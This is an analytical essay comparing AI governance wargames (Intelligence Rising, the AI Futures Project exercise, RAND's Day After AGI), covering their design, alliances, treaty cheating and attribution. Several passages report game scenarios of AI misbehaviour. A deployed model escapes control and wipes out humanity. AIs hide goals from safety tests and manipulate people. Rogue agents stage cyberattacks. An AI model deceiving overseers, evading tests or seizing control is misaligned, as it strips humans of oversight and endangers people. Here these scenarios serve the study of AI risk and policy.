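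The facilitator resolves the hack last, giving China three dice because it has a cyber power of 3. One success would normally be enough, which China would have a 70% chance of rolling. Because the Americans have strengthened Alphabet's security, the facilitator requires two successes, and the chance drops to 26%. China rolls 2, 5 and 6. The 5 and 6 are successes, so China gets the model, and the facilitator tells only China.

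The facilitator then announces the public news. Alphabet's new product has filled the internet with machine-written spam. The spam becomes a concern and lowers global stability to 6. The two companies have signed their pledge, and Tencent has a language model of its own.

On the next turn, the Chinese government can start using a language model. Alphabet doesn't know about the theft and may well conclude that Tencent gave its own model to Beijing. Tencent knows that Alphabet tried to take its researcher while signing a pledge with it. Both companies now have a reason to doubt the pledge they signed last turn, though Alphabet's would be mistaken. The facilitator could also ask each company privately whether it is doing the tests. Otherwise the pledge might hold only because nobody thought to use an action to break it.

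The facilitator has resolved eight policy actions and five research projects. They had no rule to follow when they required two successes for the hack, had the researcher report the job offer and took a point off global stability. A facilitator who thought American security measures were useless would have given China a 70% chance of succeeding, while one who thought they were excellent might have ruled the theft impossible.

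### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has published only a short description of its exercise. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes it as a simulation of AI "takeoff", meaning a period of very rapid improvement. Participants go through a scenario like *AI 2027* in roles such as the US President, China or the head of a leading AI company. A reader who wanted to help build the online version commented that he could find "precious little mechanical information". Players and local organisers have supplied more details.

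The session in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. It writes code as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts in a growing range of other work. The AI Futures Project has also used an earlier starting point, April 2027 in its scenario, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project had players take over there because it thought this was the last point at which the scenario came anywhere close to a robust prediction.

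The roles include the US government, China, the leaders and safety team of the top AI company, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Players do what their character would realistically do, given what it knows and wants. The aim is to find the most plausible future, and there are no points. The facilitator, whom the Montréal organisers call "Reality", plays everyone else in the world. When players dispute whether an action would work, the facilitator decides, rolling dice if the outcome is really uncertain. A session lasts three to four hours and each half-hour turn covers one to three months, so a game has at most eight turns and covers at most two years.

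In the run that Adler joined, AI improved at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts. In that forecast, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027 because AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their successors. The players decide how to react to this progress. If they are overwhelmed, they learn what living through the forecast might be like, but their run cannot test whether AI would really improve that fast.

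The scenario and the exercise depend on each other. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. A later run that ends much like the published story is weak confirmation of that story, because earlier runs helped shape it and it now sets the game's pace. Many players will also have read it, since the Montréal organisers recommend it as preparation.

Rolling dice for the AI's values prevents the person playing the AI from choosing them to make the game more dramatic or more pleasant. But the designers still have to decide what each number means. If four faces of a six-sided die gave the AI values that its developers did not intend, about two-thirds of runs would begin with a misaligned AI. The designers would have set that proportion themselves, so it wouldn't measure the real risk. What the players do after the roll is more informative, for example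 whether they notice the problem.

### RAND's two turns

The Day After AGI exercises take two hours and need no preparation, which makes them easier to repeat with different groups. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that they want to hear from many kinds of people because nobody knows what form AGI will take. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, and they want to know what the government should prepare beforehand.

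Ten to 16 people sit on the Principals Committee, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. RAND asks for "light" role-play. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests and responsibilities, but isn't bound by them and doesn't have to imitate any real Secretary. Some other groups drop the roles and use their own experience.

The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies a change, politics, technology and known weaknesses in computer systems are the same as today. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. The players' imaginary staff supply some possible courses of action. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players hear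 another briefing, make new recommendations and review their earlier ones. Some groups finish by "backcasting", working backwards from the crisis to identify actions that could have prevented it or limited the damage.

The Robot Insurgency scenario starts with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later, the players learn that AI agents carried it out without human control. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

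RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first doesn't change what they face in the second. Even if they recommend shutting down every vulnerable system, the agents spread anyway. The format is therefore only partly a game, if a game means that players' decisions change the situation. It is closer to a decision game with a long discussion, and RAND usually calls it an exercise. An advantage of the fixed script is that every group responds to the same events, apart from small changes RAND made between runs.

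The groups differed much more. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. In another, all 11 were current or former government officials. If groups this different raise the same problem, the problem probably doesn't depend on one profession's habits. But four runs are too few to tell whether disagreements between groups came from the players' experience or their personalities.

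### What each design gains and gives up

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise | Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach people about AI risks and explore possible futures | Help people think through very rapid AI progress | Find out what the US government should prepare |
| Roles | Two governments and two companies, usually 8–12 people in all | About a dozen, including governments, a company and the AI | 10–16 members of one US committee |
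| Length | 4–5 hours | 3–4 hours | 2 hours |
| Freedom of action | Two actions of almost any kind per turn; research follows a tree | Anything the character could realistically do | Advice to the President |
| Adjudication | Facilitator, scores and dice | Facilitator, with dice for uncertain outcomes | None; organisers write the second turn beforehand |
| Record kept | Facilitators' forms for 17 of 43 games, and some client reports | Accounts by individual players | Dedicated notetakers and published reports |

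Free action lets players surprise the designers, but it makes runs hard to compare. In Intelligence Rising, rules for research made comparison somewhat easier. But as the number of available technologies grew, some players felt overwhelmed and chose at random, settled quickly for something good enough or fixed on one distant goal. Avin and colleagues thought the game's rules had caused some of this, though real decision-makers might also struggle if AI opened up new options quickly. Other players ignored the listed technologies and invented their own products and organisations, so the game still allowed some free action.

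Comparing runs also requires a record of them. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator fills in a form describing the early, middle, late and final stages of the game and ranking how strongly 11 themes appeared, such as spying or competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for only 40% of the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse. They had also helped to design the game and had just spent several hours running it.

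RAND uses a dedicated notetaker. Analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from different runs. They look for the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities the players wanted and the "playbooks", or response plans, that the government should write. This focus makes the results useful to officials, but it also influences what the players say. People who have just faced an overwhelming attack will nearly always name something when the organisers ask what they would like to have had. Their list is a good source of ideas for preparation, but it doesn't show that any item would have worked or been worth its cost.

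A realistic game takes time to play. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had worked hard on a shorter version of Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work", although groups can finish an abridged game in about three hours. Players need several turns to make a promise, benefit from it, come to regret it and face the consequences. RAND's two-hour game is too short for that, but a former deputy secretary is much more likely to be available for a morning than for a whole day, so a game's length affects who plays. A short game with experienced officials may be more realistic about how government works than a long one with students, but less realistic about how relations between rivals change.

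The games also cover very different spans of time. A turn represents one to three months in the AI Futures Project's exercise and represented one or two years in the free-form version of Intelligence Rising, while RAND's entire Robot Insurgency scenario covers little more than a week. A president does far more in a year or two than a handful of actions can capture, so a game with turns that long can represent only the broad direction of policy. RAND's players can debate which systems to shut down that night, but the scenario ends too soon to show them if their decision would ruin a treaty three years later.

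Meeting in person helps with realism and record-keeping. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that online players were more likely to get distracted by email and that in-person teams tended to come up with more creative actions. Facilitators also had trouble following the overall story online because so much of it took place in parallel video calls and private messages, so they may miss the conversation in which two teams make a deal. Playing online does make it easier to include people who live far apart.

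### Playing an AI that is smarter than any human

Adler saw a problem with playing the AI, since a real superintelligence could probably think of better plans than any of his. The gap grows during the session because the AI improves every round while the person playing it stays the same. Schelling's point about the things that would never occur to one person applies here to everyone in the room. Neither the AI's player nor the facilitator can introduce a move that none of them could think of.

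Some of an AI's advantages over people are easier to represent than others. An AI that works faster than people could take extra actions each turn. An AI with many copies could have several players, and one that has broken into everyone's computers could read the other teams' secret orders. The facilitator can also let the AI's player name a result without explaining how to achieve it. In an ordinary role-playing game, someone who can't pick locks can still play a thief, because the dice decide whether the lock opens. Similarly, the AI's player could announce a cyberattack that no human expert would detect, and the facilitator could rule that it works.

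This helps with the player's limits but leaves the facilitator to decide what a superhuman AI could do, which is one of the main things people disagree about. A sceptical facilitator might say the attack fails because the target's computers aren't connected to the internet, which makes the AI about as dangerous as a talented hacker. Another might assume the AI found a way in, which could let it do almost anything.

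Persuasion is even harder to simulate. Suppose the AI wants the President to cancel a safety inspection. The AI's player can make the argument in their own words, but then the President faces only human persuasion. Or the facilitator can tell the President's player that the argument was irresistible, but then the player doesn't get to make the decision, and nobody learns from the run how a person would respond.

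These problems affect how much evidence a game's result provides. If the human teams keep control of the AI, the result is only weak evidence that real people could, because a real superintelligence would plan better than the person playing it. If the AI takes over, the evidence looks stronger, provided that the facilitator judged its plan correctly. One person made up that plan in half an hour, and a more intelligent AI should do at least as well. But if the facilitator let the plan succeed when it would have failed in reality, the victory doesn't establish a minimum for what a real AI could do. The AI may also have won because the human teams played badly, or because its player copied tricks from *AI 2027* that the others failed to recognise.

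The role is still useful for studying the stages before superintelligence, when a person can more plausibly stand in for the AI. A player who has to protect an AI's goals while its developers watch must decide when to cooperate, what to hide and whom to approach for help. Those choices can reveal weaknesses in the developers' precautions, which engineers can then check directly without assuming that the player thought like a machine.

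Intelligence Rising mostly avoids the problem of having people imitate a superior mind, because none of its four teams plays the AI. Transformative AI arrives near the end and the facilitator decides whether it is safe, so the most important event in the game depends on a single ruling. Players can't discover that an AI has been deceiving them for three turns unless the facilitator invents the deception.

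RAND scripts the AI's actions instead of having someone play it. The rogue agents have no known motives, so players don't have to work out what the agents are thinking and can concentrate on what a government would do without knowing that. But the agents never respond to the players' plan for fighting them, because the exercise ends soon after the players recommend it and no one is assigned to find a way around it.

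## Who allies with whom in these games, and do agreements hold?

The players in RAND's Day After AGI exercises all advise the same President, so the exercises cannot show which rivals would join forces. In Intelligence Rising, teams can make deals with one another, hide them and break them. The 2025 journal version of the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues describes what the teams did in 43 games. The United States led the push for a pause in AI development in one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, and China led it in another.

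### What three facilitators remember

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who facilitated none, gave each facilitator the forms they had filled in after their own games. These forms covered only 17 of the 43 games. Each facilitator then separately wrote answers to three questions, one of which was about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviours. The three then sorted their answers into groups in a session that Saeri led.

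The facilitators first wrote separate lists, which made it harder for one person's views to dominate, but they had already been swapping lessons for years. A treaty that collapses in the last ten minutes is also easier to remember than one that everybody quietly kept. The study contains few counts, so most of its findings are no more precise than "often" or "in quite a few games".

The players differed from typical citizens and typical officials. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, with 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers.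 Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, eight online, and none in China.

### Teams pair off by country

The four teams, two governments and two companies, could split into pairs in three ways. Players tended to form national blocs, with each government siding with its own country's company. The two governments could also have united to restrain the companies, or each government could have worked with the other country's company.

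Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together around one table, though nobody had told them to and the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American government players spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies and often had to offer something in return, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, though some refused. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did.

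By the middle of a game, players were setting up joint organisations, such as an industry body for AI safety or a public-private partnership to develop more capable AI. Late in the game, the Chinese government often nationalised its company, while the American government usually settled for a partnership. In these partnerships, the company often decided whether to deploy radically transformative AI, while the government provided military protection.

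The organisers encouraged national blocs by choosing two rival countries and giving each at least one company. With teams for India, France, Alphabet and Tencent, the same players might have formed different alliances. The designers had tried adding other teams in the free-form years, but found that those without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out simplified the game but also removed countries that might have mediated or changed sides.

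The design explains even more of the contrast over nationalisation. When American players tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators made them pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power that represented the company's legal challenge. If an attempt must pass two such checks, each with a 50% chance, three-quarters of attempts will fail, however much the players want to succeed. The checks may be realistic, but they reflect the facilitators' view of American politics, so the rarity of American nationalisation in the games is not evidence for that view.

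The Chinese teams sat together from the start, and American companies wanted something in return for their help, because the players chose to play them that way, not because of the extra checks. These choices are reasonable evidence of how educated Westerners expect the two countries to behave, but weaker evidence of how the countries would actually behave.

### Few treaties, and usually a cheat

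Once the teams have formed national blocs, the most important remaining agreement is between the United States and China. In many games the two sides began serious talks only when somebody was close to radically transformative AI, and then ran out of time. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow its development or to develop it jointly. Even in those, at least one party usually cheated, typically a team with a lot of research capacity. In one game, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing the frontier of AI before all the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret.

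Cheating can be frequent even when each player is usually honest. If four parties each have an 80% chance of keeping a treaty, the chance that all four keep it is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so at least one defects about 59% of the time. With two parties, at least one defects 36% of the time. For a four-party treaty to hold nine times out of ten, each party would have to be about 97% reliable. These figures assume that the parties decide independently, but in practice one team's suspicion can spread to the others, and good inspections can deter them all.

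The way facilitators checked for cheating may also have encouraged it. In an optional step called a defection check, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying with the treaty or trying to defect, and indicated how easy defection would be. Even players who had signed in good faith were thus told that cheating was possible and perhaps easy. But never asking would discourage cheating, because a team would then have to use one of its two policy actions to break a treaty. To be more neutral, facilitators could ask every team to write down how it will carry out each agreement, without mentioning defection.

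Agreements were easier to break when players had put less effort into verification, or checking that everyone complies, yet players rarely made audits of AI developers a priority. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and signing treaties with strict verification.

Players also have more reason to cheat near the end of a session. Suppose two AI developers choose each turn between taking care and rushing, with the same payoffs as in the one-off version. A developer that breaks an agreement to take care gains 1 that turn (4 rather than 3). If its rival rushes from then on, the developer loses 1 in every later turn (2 rather than 3), so cheating leaves it worse off if at least two more turns follow. On the last turn, the rival has no chance to respond, so cheating leaves the developer better off.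 Players know roughly when a session will finish, and the facilitators recall hasty agreements that collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

Real governments, unlike players, have no fixed end point, but a leader might still treat the arrival of transformative AI as the last turn if they believed that nobody could punish the winner of the race. The game more or less builds in that belief, so the late betrayals are better evidence of how it affects players than of how long treaties last in general.

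Some agreements failed because one party's government changed. The game holds an American presidential election every two turns, or four years of game time, and decides it with a dice roll adjusted for conditions such as unemployment. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, other countries could often no longer rely on earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". The study reports no similar pattern when a Democrat replaced a Republican, and its facilitators found that even American players were bad at switching between presidents of different parties. The pattern may therefore reflect the players as much as the Republican Party. The more general risk that a new administration abandons its predecessor's deal is real, but it was evident without the game.

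The evidence that treaties are rare is stronger than the evidence on how often teams cheat on them. The rules allowed treaties, many players already worried about AI risk, and the facilitators believe in cooperation, all of which should have made treaties more common. But the game rewards winning, and teams playing superpowers have only a few hours to build trust.

### When the runner-up attacks

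In quite a few games, the bloc about to lose the race attacked the one about to win. For example, China and Tencent might learn that Alphabet was close to transformative AI and launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal the technology. American blocs did the same when they were behind. Chinese attacks were more common when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety.

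Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft on the final turn then wiped out the research lead, which could set off more attacks or push the blocs into negotiating. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their AI in a hurry.

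A safe project did not reassure the runner-up, which also feared living permanently under the winner's values. The facilitators saw some very strong safety efforts fail because the runner-up started a conflict to avoid that outcome. They came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that democratic and non-democratic governments will both survive. Such an agreement has to be enforced after one side has won. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building safeguards for it into the AI and letting the other side verify them, which would mean opening each country's most sensitive technology project to its main rival.

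Two analysts who did not rely on these games describe a similar danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China mathematically. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, regardless of what the rival does. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable at each step. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues from history that great powers facing this kind of threat have sometimes started preventive wars.

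This makes the runner-up's motive more plausible, but Root and Mazarr assume, as the game's designers do, that the leader might gain overwhelming power. If AI gives the leader only a modest advantage, or rivals can catch up within months, a government has much less reason to risk a war.

The frequency of the attacks is less convincing, because the victory rules encourage desperate moves. A trailing team might have a 5% chance of winning if it waits and a 20% chance if it attacks, but attacking might also carry a 50% chance of destroying the world. A player who cares only about winning will attack, because second place and the end of the world are both defeats. A real government would prefer second place. Many players no doubt did too, but a game with a winner still gives them a reason to attack.

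### Stopping early and refusing to stop late

No team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Nearly every game had at least one team that championed AI safety, and companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important it was, but they still cut corners on safety in the endgame.

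A run in Paris ended the same way. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game Gruetzemacher moderated for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which Gruetzemacher said had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Later, when human-level AI was within reach, no team put any of that turn's resources into safety research. Gruetzemacher warned the teams that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time and that their best chance was to collaborate. They kept racing, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

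The players chose to deploy the model, but the game and its moderator determined how it behaved. The moderator told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". TIME also points out that the designers built their view of AI, as imminent and probably dangerous, into the rules. The run is therefore some evidence about how people behave in a race, but almost none about whether AI would kill everyone.

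Pausing earlier worked much better. When players agreed to stop before anyone reached transformative AI, they had time to check that their systems were safe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that this often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the refusal to delay at the end, because a team that holds back on the final turn acts alone and may let a rival deploy first. In an earlier joint pause, nobody is about to win and everyone gives up something.

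Players who coordinate get better endings partly because they make fewer safety rolls. When several teams reach transformative AI on the last turn, each rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. If three developers each have an 80% chance of deploying safely, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8^3, or about 51%. If they merged into one project with the same 80% chance, the chance of a safe deployment would rise from 51% to 80% without any improvement in safety research.

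In reality, the developers' chances might not be independent. If all three relied on the same safety technique, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of a good ending would be closer to 80%. A safe AI might also contain an unsafe one, which would make having several projects less dangerous than the rule implies. Or rivalry could make every developer more careless, and the 80% would be too high.

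Groups that agree on a pause are probably also more cooperative and careful in other ways, so they might have had better endings even without one. Some groups can agree to stop early, but it isn't possible to tell from the games how much the pause itself helped. The facilitators also thought that such caution was perhaps less realistic.

The teams' refusal to delay late in the game is harder to dismiss as the result of prompting, since the facilitators were prompting players to consider delaying. If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and each had a 10% chance of delaying, there would have been only a 1.5% chance that none did. But the choice came when the game was nearly over, so a team that delayed would give up its best chance to win and have no later turn to benefit from waiting. A company with years of business ahead of it might see more value in waiting six months. Still, the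 pattern shows that people who know and care about AI risk may press ahead under competition, even when they have just heard that they can wait.

### A pause led by Washington and one led by Beijing

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two AI Futures Project runs that varied which government wanted to stop AI development. In one, the American government was more competent and more worried about an AI takeover than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the other, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it also considered American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved as they thought their characters really would. Humans easily won the American-led run because the pause succeeded, but the AIs easily won the Chinese-led run.

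Kwa explains the difference by what each country could expect without a deal, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). A country with a better alternative can demand more from a deal. Without one, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose the race and face the same risk, so it was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China sought support for a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States.

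As an invented example, suppose that a future in which people keep control of AI is worth 100 in total, and that after a race the United States would get 90 and China 10. A race carries a 40% risk of losing control, which leaves everyone with nothing, and a pause cuts the risk to 10%. If both governments believe these figures, the United States expects 54 from racing (60% of 90) and China expects 6 (60% of 10). A pause leaves an expected 90 to share. The United States does better than racing with any share above 60%, and China with any share above about 7%, so a wide range of deals would benefit both.

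If the American government thinks there is no risk at all, it expects racing to yield 90% of the future and will not stop for less. A worried China would still be better off with 8% or 9% than with a race. But the Chinese government in this run had ruled out American dominance, so no acceptable deal remained. Even if China led in safety research and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, it would have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not fear a takeover.

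Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. China was also at a disadvantage because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves three turns if each lasts three months. An organiser wanted to rerun the scenario to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal at the beginning.

China might gain some leverage from the chip supply. During the run, conventional missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more important. If the chips in use equal 20 months of production, another month's production adds 5%. If three-quarters of those chips are destroyed, it adds 20%. A country that could cut off Taiwan's exports would then negotiate from a much stronger position, though it might also start a war. In about a third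 of the more recent Intelligence Rising games in the study, computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan. Disrupting the chip supply usually slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made everyone more suspicious.

The two AI Futures runs differed in more than which country wanted a pause. The person playing the AI draws its goals at random, and in the Chinese-led run the AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests did not detect these goals because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided. The AIs were very persuasive and used conflicts between people to advance their goals. If the AI in the American-led run had milder goals, the pause deserves less credit for how that run turned out.

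The American-led run also took the hardest step for granted. It assumed that Washington wanted a slowdown, so players could explore what would happen next but not whether Washington would ever want one. The run resembled *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That plan depends on what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown". In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that Washington would want this. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and he argues that Washington is most likely to reject those concessions. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

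Both sides would also have to believe that the other was not cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project has less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario and concludes that cheating would not be worth trying. That conclusion doesn't follow from the estimate alone, because it also depends on how bad failure would be. At a 10% chance of success, cheating is worthwhile if the gain from winning is more than nine times the loss from failing. If failure only brings back the race that would have happened anyway, the loss may be small. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection, that China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project never won, because the treaty would still slow the United States.

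Kwa's explanation is more useful than the tally of one success and one failure. Readers can assess it without trusting the game, by asking what each country would expect if talks failed. It also suggests that persuading China of the danger achieves little if Washington and the leading American company remain unconvinced.

### Who is playing China?

Most players in the 43 games came from Europe or the United States, and many were visibly more comfortable in Western roles. The facilitators add that a confident performance is not necessarily accurate. Vermilion's *Struggling Through the Problem Set* reviews an exercise in which 25 international experts spent two days at Syracuse University in August 2025 working out how China might invade Taiwan. Intelligence Rising players, by comparison, have a few hours to understand the Chinese leadership while also running its AI policy.

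These players made China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and usually more predictable. When China won the race, it had often reduced the risks from AI as far as possible. The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. But over the years they became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states.

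Many of the players already worried about AI, which could explain why China looks more responsible in these games, whatever its real leaders think. This is a simpler explanation than insight into Beijing. Someone playing China faces no elections and has a company that does what it is told, so they can carry out the safety policy they would want from any government, while someone playing the American president has to deal with voters, Congress and a company that wants favours. "Optimal China" went further and made concern about AI part of the role.

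The close Chinese bloc, the easy nationalisations and the careful Chinese government all depend on this portrayal, so they are a weak basis for policy towards the real China. The runner-up's attacks depend on it less, because American blocs attacked too. The refusal to delay deployment depends on it least, because it appeared whichever team was deploying. In addition, the players in four of the games came from AI companies, so those who played an American developer knew that business well.

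## How do players decide when they do not know what is happening?

Players in RAND's Day After AGI exercises have to advise the President while still unsure who attacked the country, what a new AI can do or how long they have to act. They often know much less than a team in Intelligence Rising, which may never find out who stole its technology but knows who its rivals are and what they are trying to build. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds.

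### One attack, several suspects

Fifty people took part in the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which began in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries. The other 33 were analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks.

In the first briefing, players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible.

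Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. The players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and thought the United States would have to respond assertively to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States would need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they thought the United States and China would have to cooperate at once to lock down networks before it spread.

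A government can't easily do all of this at once. Sending an American fleet toward the Taiwan Strait would give Beijing a good reason to refuse any request about its networks. But a government that shares its weaknesses with China will have helped its enemy if China turns out to be the attacker.

The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, though players could still regret them for reasons other than misidentifying the culprit. Disconnecting a healthy data centre could make a hospital's records unavailable, for example, and the players worried about the effects of emergency measures on society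 and the economy.

In the second turn, after learning that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also wished the two governments already had a back channel for such a crisis. This fits what players said in the first turn. But the same briefing also told them how far the agents had spread, so even a group that still suspected China might have wanted foreign help by then.

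Even when players knew that AI agents were responsible, they asked for ways to find out who had built or owned the agents, and whether their release was an accident or an attack. If a Chinese company had built the agents and lost control of them, China's government would share the blame, and Washington needed its help more than any other government's. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis, even though they were asking for China's cooperation.

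### What the players wished they had

Many players thought the United States could not cope with such an attack today, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread this far. Most of what they asked for would therefore have to be in place before the crisis.

They wanted a team that could quickly capture a hostile AI, study it, trace it to its source and design countermeasures. The government would depend on others for this, because most people with the right skills work for AI companies and the owners of infected networks hold much of the evidence.

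All four groups wanted to shut down the riskiest machines while leaving the rest running, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most exposed, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines, since an AI that controls a robot's software could presumably disable a software switch. Many manufacturers, some of them abroad, would have to agree to this. Two groups raised concerns about civil rights and security, and a switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city would be an attractive target for hackers.

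Every group also wanted to attack the agents in the second turn. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. Players didn't know the agents' motives, and the agents didn't communicate, so players asked for research into how a rogue AI might think and how to talk to it. The findings could change their choice of weapon. For example, an agent that mainly wants to survive might accept a bargain, but attacking it first could rule that out.

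Some requests conflicted with others. At least some players in every group argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would take AI, and they wanted plans to keep research on these defences going during a crisis. The researchers would need computing power just as other players were disconnecting data centres. Every group also recommended large-scale cooperation with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to arrange it.

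### What is better attribution worth?

An invented example shows why attribution mattered so much to the players. Suppose either China launched the attack or an AI agent acted alone. The United States can confront China, work with China, or strengthen its own defences without blaming anyone. Each result has a score, and higher is better for the United States.

| Response | Score if China did it | Score if a rogue AI did it | Expected score if China is 30% likely | If 60% likely | If 80% likely |
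|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 80 | 0 | 24 | 48 | **64** |
| Work with China | 20 | 100 | **76** | 52 | 36 |
| Strengthen defences only | 50 | 70 | 64 | **58** | 54 |

The expected score of a response is the sum of its two possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. If there is a 60% chance that China did it, confronting China has an expected score of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48. With these scores, the United States should work with China when the probability that China did it is below 50%, confront it when the probability is above 70%, and only strengthen its defences in between. Strengthening defences does tolerably well in both cases, so it is the best response when the evidence is mixed, even though it is never the best once the culprit is known.

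Suppose that the probability is 60% and an investigation could establish the truth with certainty. The government would then have a 60% chance of confronting China and scoring 80, and a 40% chance of working with China and scoring 100. The average is 88, compared with 58 without the investigation, so the investigation is worth 30 points. If the initial probability were only 10%, the government would expect 92 from working with China, and certainty would raise that to 98, a gain of 6. A report that only moved the probability from 60% to 65% would be worth nothing, because the best response would stay the same.

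Real investigations are sometimes wrong. If this one identified the right culprit 80% of the time, whichever culprit it was, acting on its answer would give an average of 72.8, a gain of about 15 points and half the gain from a certain answer. If the attack spreads during the investigation and lowers every result by 20 points, waiting is still worthwhile for a certain answer but not for one that is 80% reliable.

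People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what to do, because they score mistakes differently. Someone who thinks that wrongly confronting China could start a nuclear war might score that mistake at −100 instead of 0. They would then want to be 85% sure of China's guilt, rather than 70%, before confronting it.

### Doubt can slow a response or speed it up

In three games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, players disagreed about how sure they had to be of who was behind a cyberattack. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes how experts from government, industry and research played cabinet-level officials after a deadly attack. The organisers wrote each attack as the work of Russia, China or Iran, but varied how strongly the evidence pointed to the attacker.

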